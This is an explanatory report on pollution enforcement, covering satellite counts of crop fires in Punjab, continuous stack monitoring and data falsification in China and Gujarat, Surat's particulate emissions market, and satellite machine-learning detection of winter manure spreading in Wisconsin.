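Late burning has also made the smoke harder to trace. The official estimate of stubble burning's share of Delhi's fine-particle pollution reached 13.3 percent on 14 November 2026, although only 80 fires were counted that day in Punjab, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh. On 8 November, the night of the Diwali festival, the share was 5 percent, with 1,152 fires counted in Punjab alone. Experts who spoke to Business Standard mostly attribute the mismatch to the time the wind takes to carry smoke to Delhi. Fires missing from the count could also be part of the explanation, and iFOREST wants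 the government's forecasters to revise their method for that reason.

### The regulator's answer in 2026

In February 2026 the central government was still telling Parliament that fires had fallen by about 90 percent since 2022, according to New Kerala's *90% Plunge in Stubble Burning in Punjab, Haryana, Reports Centre* (2026). The government's answer described 31 flying squads, more than 20,000 field staff and a "Parali Protection Force" (*parali* is stubble). It also mentioned late-hour patrols, so officials evidently knew about the evening fires.

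In September CAQM asked ISRO to make its fire data more accurate and to distinguish fires by intensity. In mid-October the central government told states to monitor burning after 3 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm* (2026). Punjab used drones for the first time, along with low-cost sensors in the districts with the most fires.

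Geostationary data also entered the public debate, mostly through outsiders. iFOREST's Fire Watch platform checks for fires every 15 minutes. Hindustan Times' *Delhi's smog came from farm fires lit after NASA's satellite passed* (2026) used India's weather satellite to show a surge of evening burning in the four days before 1 November. Delhi's air had been far cleaner on two October nights with the same weather. The comparison supports blaming the fires, but a few nights can't rule out other sources of smoke.

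*Punjab logs highest number of stubble burning cases* (Bajwa, 2026) gives the final figures for the season. Punjab had 7,206 fires, 40.9 percent more than in 2025, while Haryana had 362, down 45.3 percent. The total for the two states and the area around Delhi was 7,682, up 26.3 percent on the year but still 90.2 percent below 2021. Madhya Pradesh, farther south, went from 17,067 fires to 6,895 in one year, but that fall should be checked against burnt area before it is treated as progress.

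Punjab's count may have risen because farmers burned more, or because they went back to burning at midday when patrols began coming in the evening. The comparison with earlier years suggests that the institute kept its old method, so the new drones probably don't account for the increase. A burnt-area map for 2026 would help to show whether farmers burned more.

### From a detected fire to a fine

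Prokerala's *Punjab records more stubble-burning cases than entire 2025 season* (2026) gives the state pollution board's enforcement figures up to 18 November:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Fires recorded | 6,718 |
| Fields inspected | 6,244 |
| Fire confirmed on the ground | 2,664 |
| Fines imposed | 2,361 |
| Red entries in land records | 2,149 |
| Criminal cases opened | 2,033 |

Inspectors confirmed a fire at 43 percent of the fields they visited, but that figure may understate the share of satellite detections that were real fires. The inspectors are not neutral, because Punjab had issued 1,958 warnings and notices to the officials responsible for preventing fires, and officials held responsible for fires have a reason not to confirm them. Some inspectors may also have arrived after the farmer had ploughed, or gone to the wrong field, since one pixel can cover several farms.

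The fines totaled Rs 11.8 million, of which the state had collected Rs 4.2 million. The average fine was almost exactly Rs 5,000, the rate for farms under two acres. Most farms in Punjab are bigger than that, so officials seem to be charging nearly everyone the lowest rate.

Suppose the satellites detect one fire in ten, which is about what the iFOREST timings imply for large fires. Officials impose fines for 35 percent of recorded fires, so the chance of a Rs 5,000 fine is 3.5 percent and the expected fine is Rs 175. Even if every fire led to a fine, Rs 5,000 would be less than the pay of one labourer. If penalties deter anyone in Punjab, the criminal cases and red entries are probably the reason.

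### Off days, dark hours and small clearings

Polluters elsewhere have found similar gaps in monitoring. Zou found that the air around part-time US monitors was only slightly cleaner on monitored days, whereas in Punjab over 90 percent of large fires fall outside the satellite's observation window. An American factory has to cut its output or run its filters harder to clean up for a day, but a farmer only has to wait until the afternoon to light a fire.

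The ships in Vollaard's study, which dumped oil at night when the evidence was easier to contest, are a closer match. Geostationary fire counts have a similar difficulty, because a detection can be too vague to support a charge. A geostationary pixel over Punjab is several kilometres wide and can contain hundreds of farms. A detection can show that somebody was burning at 6 pm and roughly where to send a patrol, but officials cannot tell whom to fine unless the patrol arrives quickly or a sharper image shows the scar the next day.

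In the Amazon, satellite alerts missed small clearings. Brazil's space agency began sending the alerts to the environmental police in 2004, using MODIS images that showed only clearings larger than about 25 hectares. *Changes in Size of Deforested Patches in the Brazilian Amazon* (Rosa, Souza and Ewers, 2012) used annual maps that show much smaller clearings. It found that clearings of 6.25 to 50 hectares made up 30 percent of the deforestation in 2002 and 73 percent in 2009, while the share from clearings larger than 1,000 hectares fell from 13 to 3 percent.

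Small clearings covered slightly less forest than before, since total deforestation fell by about two-thirds over those years and 73 percent of what remained is about 25 percent of the 2002 total. Some landowners probably did cut their big clearings into small ones to stay below the limit, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, that alerts and other new policies stopped many of the large clearings and did little about the small ones. The size class also includes some clearings above the limit, since the system could detect one of 40 hectares.

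## Stack monitors in China and in Gujarat

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) consists of an instrument mounted in a chimney and the software that processes its signal. Unlike the satellites that India uses to count crop fires, which pass over a field briefly around midday, a CEMS measures around the clock, so a factory gains nothing by delaying emissions until evening. Regulators in China and India have ordered many of their largest polluters to install these systems. But the plant normally buys the monitor and pays the company that services it, so the readings are still self-reported data.

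### From the chimney to the regulator

A regulator can estimate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. The Maharashtra Pollution Control Board's *Continuous emissions monitoring and pilot Emissions Trading Scheme (ETS) for particulate matter* (2013) explains that this doesn't work for particulates (soot and dust), because the amount released depends on how the fuel burns and how well the filters work. Particulates therefore have to be measured at the stack.

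A CEMS for a gas such as sulfur dioxide usually draws smoke through a probe in the stack and along a tube to an analyser. The analyser shines light through the sample and calculates the concentration from the light the gas absorbs. Dust monitors typically sit in the stack and measure how the particles scatter light or how much electric charge they carry. A computer at the plant averages the readings and sends them to the regulator's server.

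The raw signal means little until someone calibrates it against a known quantity. For a gas, a technician feeds the analyser clean gas and then gas of a known strength. For dust, laboratories in the Indian state of Gujarat take physical samples from the stack while the monitor is running and fit a straight line:

true concentration = m × raw reading + c

If m is 2 and c is 10, a raw reading of 80 converts to 170 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³), which is above Gujarat's usual limit of 150. If m were wrongly set at 1.5, the same raw reading would convert to 130, and the plant would appear to comply until the next calibration.

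Concentration is the mass of pollutant in each cubic metre of gas, so the software multiplies it by the gas flow to get the mass emitted. A stack with a cross-section of 1 square metre and gas rising at 10 metres a second releases 36,000 cubic metres an hour, so at 100 mg/m³ it emits 3.6 kilograms of dust an hour. At the same concentration and flow rate, a plant that runs twice as long emits twice as much.

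In Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, plants install the monitors, sign maintenance contracts with the vendors and arrange calibration twice a year, according to slides by an official of the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (Patel, 2021, *Emissions Trading Scheme*). The regulator's officers can follow the live readings on a website and a phone app. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* that a monitor costs each plant about $5,000 a year.

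### Where false data can enter

People can falsify a reading before the sample reaches the analyser. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an blocked the inlets of air-quality stations with cotton gauze to make the city's air look cleaner, and a court convicted them the next year. Those stations measured city air rather than factory emissions, but China has also prosecuted firms for similar tampering. In some cases, staff moved the sampling tube of a waste-water monitor into a container of clean water. The analyser then measures the wrong sample accurately, and even a tamper-proof connection sends the regulator a false result.

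In other prosecutions, staff or contractors had changed the software settings so that the system reported less pollution than it had measured. A false calibration has the same effect and is probably harder to prove, since a wrong value of m can be an honest mistake.

A plant can also send no data. Monitors break, and power and internet connections fail, so a gap in the record does not prove wrongdoing. But filters and scrubbers cost money to run, and a plant can turn them off during a gap without leaving a trace. Unless the regulator penalizes missing hours, a dirty plant is better off with a broken monitor than a working one.

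### Stack readings and satellite readings in China

China's environment ministry began requiring CEMS at certain plants, mostly large emitters, in 2007. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared some of those readings with data from an instrument outside the plants' control.

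The researchers collected sulfur dioxide readings from 256 coal-fired power plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai between November 2013 and July 2016. On 1 July 2014, the limit for existing plants fell from 400 mg/m³ to 200 in most of the country and to 50 in the "key regions", which are populous, heavily polluted areas mainly around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta.

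The independent data came from OMI, an instrument on a NASA satellite that measures sulfur dioxide in the whole column of air above the ground. Karplus and colleagues averaged its readings within a 35-kilometre radius of each plant. Most Chinese power plants have others close by, so they kept only 35 plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity inside its circle. They then estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline, after removing seasonal patterns and differences between years. In effect, this compares the second half of 2014 with the first half at the same plants.

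| Region | Limit in mg/m³ | Change in stack readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 400 to 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 400 to 50 | −40% | about zero |

(Karplus and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, on which the 40 percent fall appears as 0.509.)

The satellite data broadly support the stack monitors outside the key regions. The satellite should show a smaller fall than the monitors, because it also picks up sulfur dioxide from sources that the new limits did not cover. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the capacity in their circle, the two measures fell by almost exactly the same amount, about 24 percent. In the key regions, the stack monitors recorded the largest improvement and the satellite showed none.

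### How far this proves falsification

Faked readings are the obvious explanation, because plants had the most to gain where the limit was hardest to meet, and Chinese penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Karplus and colleagues also looked at periods, averaging 19 days, when plants sent no data and reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions after the deadline, plants reported much better compliance after these gaps than before them. Elsewhere, readings before and after a gap were much the same. Plants could have used the gaps to adjust their monitors, but repairing their scrubbers would have produced the same pattern.

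The mismatch could have arisen even if every reading was accurate. Some plants had boilers without monitors, and a manager could have moved production to those dirtier units while the monitor on the other stack accurately recorded cleaner smoke. That would still be gaming, but a prosecutor looking for tampered equipment would not find any.

Pollution from other sources could also have hidden a real improvement. Karplus and colleagues checked other factories within 35 kilometres and found no significant change in their emissions. The check is useful but partly circular, because the data came from those factories' own monitors. It also left out workshops too small to have a monitor.

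The key-region sample is also small, with 190 monthly observations. These probably come from only seven or eight plants, since the 35 plants supplied 901 observations altogether, or about 26 each. The 40 percent fall in their stack readings has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 62 percent. If the true fall was near the bottom of that range, there was hardly any reduction for the satellite to miss.

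Many plants in the key regions were not faking compliance. The share of hours in which plants there reported meeting the limit dropped from 100 percent to about 50 percent once the stricter limit applied, and nearly half of the plants still did not comply in June 2016. A manager willing to invent numbers would have had little reason to report those violations. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was plausible but far from universal, which seems right. The method cannot identify which plants manipulated their data, since it averages over plants and months, but a regulator could use it to decide where to send inspectors.

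### Criminal penalties and remote checks

A working monitor detects almost every violation, so violating plants gain more by tampering with it. Suppose a power plant that cannot meet the limit would be fined 100,000 yuan if it reported its emissions honestly. If the fine for faking is 50,000 yuan and inspectors catch one faker in ten, faking costs an expected 5,000 yuan. To make honesty cheaper, the regulator would have to raise the fine for faking above 1 million yuan, or catch far more fakers and also raise the fine.

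China has since made faking monitoring data much riskier. In 2016 its supreme court and top prosecutor issued an interpretation that makes it a crime for a major polluter to falsify automatic monitoring data while emitting pollutants such as sulfur dioxide. The rule took effect in January 2017, after the period that Karplus and colleagues studied, so their results cannot show whether it worked. Since March 2021 the criminal law has also covered employees of outside monitoring companies who knowingly supply false reports. That year the environment minister made an unannounced visit to steel mills in Tangshan, east of Beijing, and courts later convicted 47 people from four mills over faked emissions data. National environmental monitoring regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 make polluters responsible for the accuracy of their own data.

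Chinese regulators also do more of their checking remotely. Local bureaus can compare a plant's emissions readings with its electricity use and with video from the site, and send inspectors where these disagree. Software can flag readings that a real chimney is unlikely to produce, such as a value that stays exactly the same for days. A plant whose readings average 44 mg/m³ and typically vary by about 5 either way should exceed a limit of 50 in roughly 12 percent of hours, or more than 80 hours a month. If it reports no hours above the limit and its readings bunch just below 50, someone may be altering them.

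But honest plants can also produce bunching. Scrubbers cost money to run, so a competent operator turns them up when readings approach the limit and down again afterwards, which keeps the readings just below 50. Software that flags this pattern would flag some of the best-run plants. The problem is worse if faking is rare. Suppose 2 percent of 14,410 firms fake their data, and the software flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the honest firms. It would flag about 230 fakers and 700 honest firms, so only about one flag in four would be right. That is good enough for choosing where to inspect but far too weak for a criminal charge.

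### Citizens' appeals about CEMS violations

China publishes the hourly readings, so anyone can look for violations. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease*, tested whether citizen complaints about them help. The researchers randomly divided 24,620 firms with CEMS into groups, according to a policy brief from The 2035 Initiative (2024). Over eight months, volunteers reported nearly 3,000 violations by these firms. For some firms, volunteers appealed to the regulator publicly on social media. For others, they sent nearly identical complaints privately to the regulator or the firm. They made no appeals about another group.

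Private complaints reduced violations by 25 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability*, estimated that public appeals reduced violations by 60 percent, air pollution emissions by 12.4 percent and water pollution by 3.8 percent. The regulators already had the readings, so the complaints gave them no new information, but they made it politically riskier to ignore a violation. Local officials have to promote economic growth as well as enforce pollution rules, and the experiment suggests that public posts shifted their attention towards avoiding unrest over pollution. When the researchers made a post more visible, the probability of an on-site investigation rose by nearly 65 percent.

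The researchers also tested whether attention to some firms allowed others to pollute more, by varying the share of firms in each prefecture (a district below the province) that were subject to appeals. They found that the other firms did not offset the reductions. This is encouraging because an agency with a fixed number of inspectors could easily have neglected those firms to deal with the ones under appeal.

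The fall in violations is weaker evidence of cleaner air than it looks, because the violations were recorded by the firms' own monitors. An embarrassed firm could have reduced its count by running its scrubbers harder or by interfering with its readings. The rise in on-site investigations makes interference less likely, since an inspector at the plant can check the monitor. A 60 percent fall in violations alongside a 12.4 percent fall in emissions is also consistent with honest reporting if many firms had been only slightly over the limit.

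### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Gujarat's regulator received false emissions readings before it had any continuous monitors. The state requires its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions by hand and report them to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on these audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors hired this way systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true level was typically higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

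For a random selection of plants, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because their managers expected the regulator to learn the truth and act on it.

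The trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, so it cannot show which change mattered most. It does rule out the explanation that auditors lacked the skill or equipment to measure properly. The normal audits went wrong because an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

### Monitors without legal force

Accurate readings matter only if the regulator can use them. In 2014 India's central regulator ordered large plants in 17 industries to install CEMS, but under the ordinary rules state regulators can use the readings only to decide where to inspect. They can penalise a plant only on the basis of a sample taken in person. Before setting up a pollution market in Surat, the Gujarat regulator and the researchers introduced CEMS in random order, so that plants still waiting for a monitor could serve as a comparison. The monitors had no clear effect on emissions,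 which were about 6 percent lower at plants that already had one. That estimate is consistent with anything from a 21 percent fall to a 13 percent rise.

The deterrence model predicts this result. No reading could lead to a fine by itself, so a plant's expected penalty hardly changed.

Regulators also struggled to get the monitors connected. CAG, India's state auditor, found that more than six years after the central order only 94 units were sending data to the Gujarat regulator's server. The regulator had taken no action against plants that had not complied. Nationally, a facility may have to stop operating if a gap in its data lasts more than 72 hours. Officials will rarely apply a rule whose only sanction is closing the factory. CEEW, a research group in Delhi, found that fewer than 7 percent of gaps lasted more than 72 hours, but these made up more than 92 percent of all the missing hours.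 Most monitors were missing more than 1,000 hours of data. Refineries sent only 36 percent of the data they should have sent, and aluminium plants 71 percent.

### A market in particulates

In 2019 the Gujarat regulator launched the world's first market in particulate emissions, in Surat. Greenstone and colleagues helped to design it and evaluated it with a randomised trial. All 318 plants in the trial burned solid fuel, mostly coal, and had to install CEMS. About 85 percent made textiles. The regulator randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules, which limit the concentration of dust in the smoke and rely on occasional visits.

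The market was a cap-and-trade system. The regulator capped the 162 plants' total dust emissions, at first at 280 tonnes a month and later at 170. It issued permits for 1 kilogram each, gave 80 percent of them to the plants according to the size of their boilers, and auctioned the rest. Plants could buy and sell permits at weekly auctions. After each period of four to six weeks, every plant had one more week to trade before it had to hold enough permits to cover its emissions.

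A plant that fell short paid 200 rupees (about $3) for each missing permit, twice the highest price the market allowed. Most plants had to deposit 200,000 rupees in advance so the regulator could collect fines without going to court. Two plants fell short in the first period. One of them had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and owed 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. It had also never paid its deposit. The regulator closed the plant and let it reopen two weeks later, after it paid.

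After that, plants held enough permits in 99 percent of cases, whereas only 66 percent of the same plants had met the concentration limit before the market began. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a plant in the market can comply by buying permits without cutting its emissions. Comparing plants in the market with the control plants is a better test. Those in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less, according to Greenstone and colleagues' summary of several estimates.

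That fall came from the cap, since total emissions in a cap-and-trade system depend on it. The cap was stricter than the old rules, the regulator tightened it further when permits proved cheap, and plants obeyed it. Trading reduced the cost of cutting emissions. Greenstone and colleagues illustrate this with two real plants under false names. At emissions of 1,090 kilograms each, removing one more kilogram of dust would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. With permits at 11.25 rupees, Surat Polyfilm gains by cutting its emissions to 366 kilograms and selling permits, and Mahadev gains by buying permits and emitting 1,814. Total emissions stay the same, and both plants save money.

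Greenstone and colleagues estimate that, across the whole market, trading reduced the cost of running pollution controls by 11 percent for the same total emissions. The figure comes from a model that infers each plant's costs from its bids for permits, assuming that a plant bids what it would cost to cut its own emissions by another kilogram. If the market covered all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel and cut their emissions by 30 percent, each plant would save about $650 a year on pollution control but spend $5,000 on monitoring. The case for the market therefore rests on longer lives for Surat's residents, which they value at 25 or more times the cost.

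The trial does not separate the effect of the market from the effect of the enforcement that came with it. Plants in the market faced a cap and tradeable permits, but they were also the only ones whose CEMS readings had legal consequences. A simpler system of automatic fines for each kilogram emitted above a fixed limit might have achieved much of the same reduction in emissions at a somewhat higher cost.

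### How missing readings were charged

When a plant in the market sent no data, the regulator filled the gap with an assumed emissions rate, which rose with the share of the week's data that was missing.

| Share of the week's data received | Rate assumed for the missing hours |
|---|---|
| Over 95% | the plant's average for the period |
| 80–95% | a rate higher than 75% of the plant's readings in the period |
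| 50–80% | a rate higher than 90% of them |
| 1–50% | the same, but also counting the previous three months |
| Under 1% | a flat 8.08 kilograms an hour |

A plant that averages 1.4 kilograms an hour, or about 1,000 a month, emits about 235 kilograms in a week. If it sends no data for the week, the regulator charges it for 1,357 kilograms. At 10 rupees a permit, the week costs about 13,600 rupees instead of 2,350, so the owner has a reason to get the monitor repaired. Plants in the market reported more of their data than control plants, especially in the early months. By the end, average weekly reporting across the trial was above 85 percent.

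The flat rate would not give the largest emitters a reason to report their emissions. Before the market began, plants emitted an average of 3.6 kilograms an hour when inspectors sampled them, but the variation was so wide that some probably emitted well over 8.08. Such a plant would need fewer permits if it sent no data than if it reported accurately. Setting the rate at the higher of 8.08 and the plant's own highest recorded hourly emissions would remove that advantage.

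When the market reopened in December 2020 after the COVID-19 lockdown, the rule also assigned high emissions to many plants that were still closed, because their monitors were sending no data. The plants petitioned the regulator, which gave them extra permits to cover the assumed emissions. Without those permits, 37 plants would have broken the rules in that period, and compliance over the whole trial would have been 97 percent. The exceptions look reasonable, but each petition gives an official the discretion that the automatic rule was meant to remove.

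### Could the Surat plants have faked it?

The trial measured emissions with the same monitors that determined how many permits a plant had to buy. Only plants in the market saved money when their monitors read low. If some of them tampered with their monitors, the tampering would appear in the trial as a fall in pollution. Greenstone and colleagues tested whether missing data could explain their result, and found that the estimated effect would shrink much only if emissions during gaps were much higher at market plants than at control plants. Those tests do not address false readings.

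The reward for cheating in Gujarat was small, which is a reason to doubt that many plants did it. At about 10 rupees a permit, a plant emitting 1,000 kilograms a month could save 5,000 rupees, or around $70, by making its monitor read half the true figure. The average control plant spent about $350,000 a year on electricity, and few managers would bribe a technician to save $70 a month. A Chinese power plant in a key region had more to gain because it faced a fixed limit of 50 mg/m³ instead of a price per kilogram. If its equipment could not meet the limit, the alternative to faking might be buying a new scrubber.

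That protection depends on low permit prices. Permits never traded above 16 rupees during the trial, but the rules allow prices up to 100 rupees. At that price, halving the same plant's reading would save it 50,000 rupees a month, so a regulator that tightened the cap enough to push prices that high would need better protection against tampering.

Surat's plants hire the vendors who maintain their monitors and arrange the calibrations, which resembles the arrangement that led Gujarat's auditors to report false figures. As in the auditor experiment, the regulator could start by assigning calibration laboratories at random, paying them from a central fund and repeating some of their tests. It already knows how to do this, and the measures would cost less than they do for audits because a calibration happens only twice a year and sets the scale for every reading until the next one.

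These questions will matter more as the approach spreads. Gujarat is setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulfur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*. Rajasthan is working on its own trading scheme. EPIC India's *Strengthening India's Industrial Oversight* (2026) reports that officials from Rajasthan and Odisha proposed using AI for routine checks of the data at a workshop on CEMS in January 2026. Such software could quickly find gaps and frozen readings, but it would be much less useful against a monitor with a false calibration, because its readings rise and fall just as real ones do.

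## Manure spreading in Wisconsin flagged from satellite images

US regulators often don't know where livestock farms are, whereas Gujarat's regulator knew where Surat's chimneys were before any plant installed a monitor. The largest farms, which regulators call concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs), confine hundreds or thousands of animals. A single big cattle farm can produce more manure in a year than Houston's residents produce in sewage.

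GAO reported in 2008 that EPA lacked comprehensive, accurate information even on how many CAFOs had permits. Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020), in *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement*, blame the lack of reliable public data partly on litigation. KMUW (2019) reported that Iowa's regulator spent more than three years searching satellite images and found over 5,000 animal facilities it hadn't known about, more than 1,000 of which may have needed state oversight. *Cal-FF*, a census of California's large farms by Stanford University's RegLab, lists 2,121 facilities, 222 of which are missing from state records.

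A farm that appears in the records may still be hard to find. Hoque, Mandal and colleagues (2026) combined farm locations from 20 states in *CAFOSat* and warned that coordinates in regulatory filings may mark an access road or the middle of a land parcel instead of the barns.

### Winter spreading

Farms store manure and spread it on fields as fertiliser. In winter, frozen ground absorbs little of it and no crops are growing to take up the nutrients, so rain or melting snow can wash it into streams. The nutrients feed algae, which use up the oxygen that fish need.

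Wisconsin treats a farm as a CAFO once its herd reaches 1,000 "animal units". Bigger animals count for more, so a dairy farm gets there with 714 cows, while a pig farm needs 2,500 animals. During February and March, a CAFO generally may not spread liquid manure at all, and may not spread solid manure on frozen or snow-covered fields. The state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) can approve exceptions in emergencies, such as an equipment failure. Smaller farms are generally exempt.

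A farm with a full manure store in February has a strong reason to break the rule, because hauling manure away or building more storage is expensive. It also has little chance of being caught, because many fields are out of sight of any road and the DNR relies mostly on complaints and the farms' own annual reports.

### Finding farms and new barns

RegLab's farm-finding model works on aerial photographs in which each pixel covers about a metre. Handan-Nader and colleagues cut the photographs of North Carolina into 1.7 million tiles. They labelled about 24,000 of these as showing pig barns, poultry barns or neither, starting from a list that two environmental groups had compiled by hand. To need fewer training examples, they retrained only the last layer of a neural network that could already recognise everyday objects. They included pictures of mobile home parks and aircraft hangars, which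 resemble barns from above, to teach the network the difference.

When the network finds a farm, the software works out which part of the tile contributed most to the score and centres a new tile there. The new tile may include a manure pond that the old one cut off, and a pond suggests that the farm raises pigs, not poultry.

People then checked 4,659 places that the model had flagged as poultry farms, and 73 percent had one. The model's list included 70 percent of the farms that the environmental groups had found. According to RegLab, it also included 589 farms that the groups had not found, though some of these may be newer than the groups' count.

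The photographs are only retaken every few years, so they are little use for catching a farm that adds barns without a permit. Chugg, Anderson and colleagues (*Enhancing Environmental Enforcement with Near Real-Time Monitoring*, 2021) used satellite images from Planet Labs, which have coarser, 3-metre pixels but arrive almost daily. They collected 145,053 images of 1,513 Indiana farms, taken in 2019. A neural network estimates the probability that each pixel in an image belongs to a barn. The software then fits two models to each farm's images for the year, one in which the buildings stay the same and one in which a new building appears on some date. A farm's score is higher the better the second model fits compared with the first.

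Only 22 of the farms had clearly expanded, and 1,414 clearly had not. At its best threshold, the software caught 19 of the 22 but also flagged about 420 unchanged farms, a precision of roughly 4 percent. Checking farms from the highest score down would mean looking at 654 unchanged farms to find all 22 expansions. The researchers' figure for a random search is 3,836, which exceeds the number of unchanged farms because their formula allows the same farm to be drawn repeatedly. Without repeats, a random search would go through about 1,350 unchanged farms, so the software roughly halves the work. That is still useful, since each check only means comparing a few pictures.

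The researchers also checked local records for some of the expanded farms, and several were listed as "vacant land" both before and after the building work. Comparable farms with permits can pay over 50 times as much property tax.

### Detecting fresh manure

Manure on snow shows up as dark streaks in satellite images. Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*, collected 57,697 Planet Labs images of 330 Wisconsin CAFOs, taken over three winters. Experts from environmental groups helped train students and staff to recognise the streaks. At least two people looked at each image, and the reviewers drew boxes around 1,813 patches of manure at 96 of the farms.

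The researchers used the boxes to retrain an existing object detector, which draws its own boxes on a new image and gives each one a confidence score. They tested it on farms left out of the training. Its precision, averaged over all confidence thresholds, was 0.94 out of 1 for picking out images that contained manure, but only 0.63 for identifying separate spreading events, which can last through several images. The human labellers found it much easier to spot manure when they could compare a field with earlier images, but a network that compared pairs of images did worse than one that looked at a single image.

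To estimate the number of spreading events in February and March 2022, the researchers grouped the detections by confidence score and checked a sample from each group by eye. Of the detections scoring above 0.75, 61 percent were real events that the detector had not already counted, compared with 20 percent of those between 0.25 and 0.5. Extrapolating from the samples, they estimated 951 events around the 330 farms. The published range of 700 to 1,203 is a 68 percent interval, and the more usual 95 percent interval would be about 460 to 1,440.

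The researchers looked up more than 30 of the detected events. Only 13 had a publicly available spreading report, and only four of those reports mentioned the event. DNR told the researchers that it could not list the emergency exceptions it had approved because it did not keep them in a database. The researchers concluded that either DNR was granting exceptions very freely or many CAFOs were breaking their permits. They also saw no drop in spreading in February and March, which they took to mean that the ban had achieved little.

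### Two field trials in one winter

DNR and the Environmental Law & Policy Center (ELPC), a Chicago advocacy group, both tried out the detector in February and March 2023. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) compare the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*.

| | DNR | ELPC |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 533 | 536 |
| Followed up | 123 | 383 |
| Field visible from a public road | not needed | 284 |
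| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |

DNR received detections that scored above 0.5 and lay on fields where a CAFO had permission to spread at other times of year. Staff at the central office discarded most of them, often because summer images showed that the dark shape was a hedge or a building. Regional specialists then visited the remaining sites or contacted the farms. They confirmed manure in 52 percent of the cases they investigated, or 12 percent of the detections DNR had received.

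ELPC sent 15 volunteers to check the highest-scoring detections within 25 kilometres of their locations. They drove about 4,300 miles and could look only from public roads. They confirmed manure on 33 percent of the fields they could see.

Both organisations confirmed about 35 percent of the detections that scored above 0.8. That is well below the 61 percent from the 2022 desk check, but 2023 had unusually little snow, which the detector depends on for contrast. DNR's screening evidently worked, because the low-scoring detections that passed it were manure as often as the high-scoring ones.

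Rothbacher and colleagues calculate that a detection sent to DNR was 77 times as likely to show manure as a random image. This figure is the 40,995 images they scanned divided by 533, so it assumes that none of the other images showed manure. However, ELPC's volunteers came across 34 spreading events by chance, including two that the detector had scored too low to send out and a third that was visible in an image but not detected.

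### Manure that broke no rule

Of the 64 events that DNR confirmed, it judged only 11 to be violations. Another 27 were attributed to spreading before 1 February, 23 were the work of smaller farms, and three were compliant for technical reasons. The detector could not distinguish these from violations because it only detects manure, and regulators have to decide whether the spreading was legal, as RegLab's Mihir Bhaskar explains in Farm Show's *Satellites And AI Zoom In On Farming Practices*. That depends on who produced the manure, how many animals they keep, when they spread it and what DNR had approved. The violations had about the same confidence scores as the legal events. They covered about twice the area on average, but 11 cases are too few to support a rule based on area.

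Regulated parties had a motive to give a January date or name a smaller neighbour, so the researchers checked older images for the 27 events with January dates. The images supported the date in 18 cases, contradicted it in five and were unclear in four. If CAFOs were responsible for all five contradicted cases and had no other excuse, the number of violations would rise from 11 to 16. For the smaller farms, specialists contacted the owners to confirm that the manure was theirs. One specialist ruled out the local CAFO because the manure on the field was solid and that farm produced only liquid manure.

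*Poopspotting*, a Wisconsin Watch article by Goldstein, gives different counts, taken from a DNR spreadsheet. The spreadsheet lists 582 detections, 30 cases of spreading during the two months and nine violations, with 22 more cases undecided. In both sets of counts, most of the spreading that DNR confirmed was legal.

This also weakens the conclusion of the 2022 study, which considered lax exceptions and permit violations as explanations for the 951 events, but not spreading by exempt neighbours or manure left over from January.

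### Why the two organisations disagreed

DNR investigated 123 cases and found 11 violations it could act on, or about one in 11, compared with four in ten for the Chicago model's hazardous-waste picks. Complaints usually lead DNR to one to three winter violations a year, so 11 was a clear increase. But Ben Uvaas, who handled the detections for DNR, told Goldstein that the increase didn't surprise him given how much time staff had spent looking. "I just don't think the juice is worth the squeeze," he said. Other staff saw some educational value in repeating the exercise every three to five years, because it had started conversations with farms about the winter rules.

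ELPC wanted to know how much manure was going onto snow, legally or not. "The water doesn't know or care where the poo came from," its lawyer Katie Garvey said. The 53 legal events disappointed DNR, but ELPC saw them as evidence that the law is too narrow.

ELPC's volunteers could check detections from the road and send DNR only the ones where they find manure. Without this screening, the detector could make DNR's job harder. At the rate of the 2023 trial, DNR would receive about 48 detections for every violation. Uvaas also expects cheap satellite images to bring complaints from the public, possibly thousands.

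### Farm size, dates and cloud

A farm can avoid the winter ban by staying just under 1,000 animal units. Rothbacher and colleagues cite research on Iowa, where hog farms of all sizes need permits, that found a suspicious number of farms reporting herds just below the regulatory threshold. Some of these farms may have kept their herds below the threshold, which is legal, while others may have under-reported them. RegLab's *cafo-iowa* dataset should help to tell these cases apart, because it compares herd sizes estimated from barn size with the permits. Nobody knows whether farms in Wisconsin also cluster below the threshold, because smaller farms there don't need a permit and so don't report their size.

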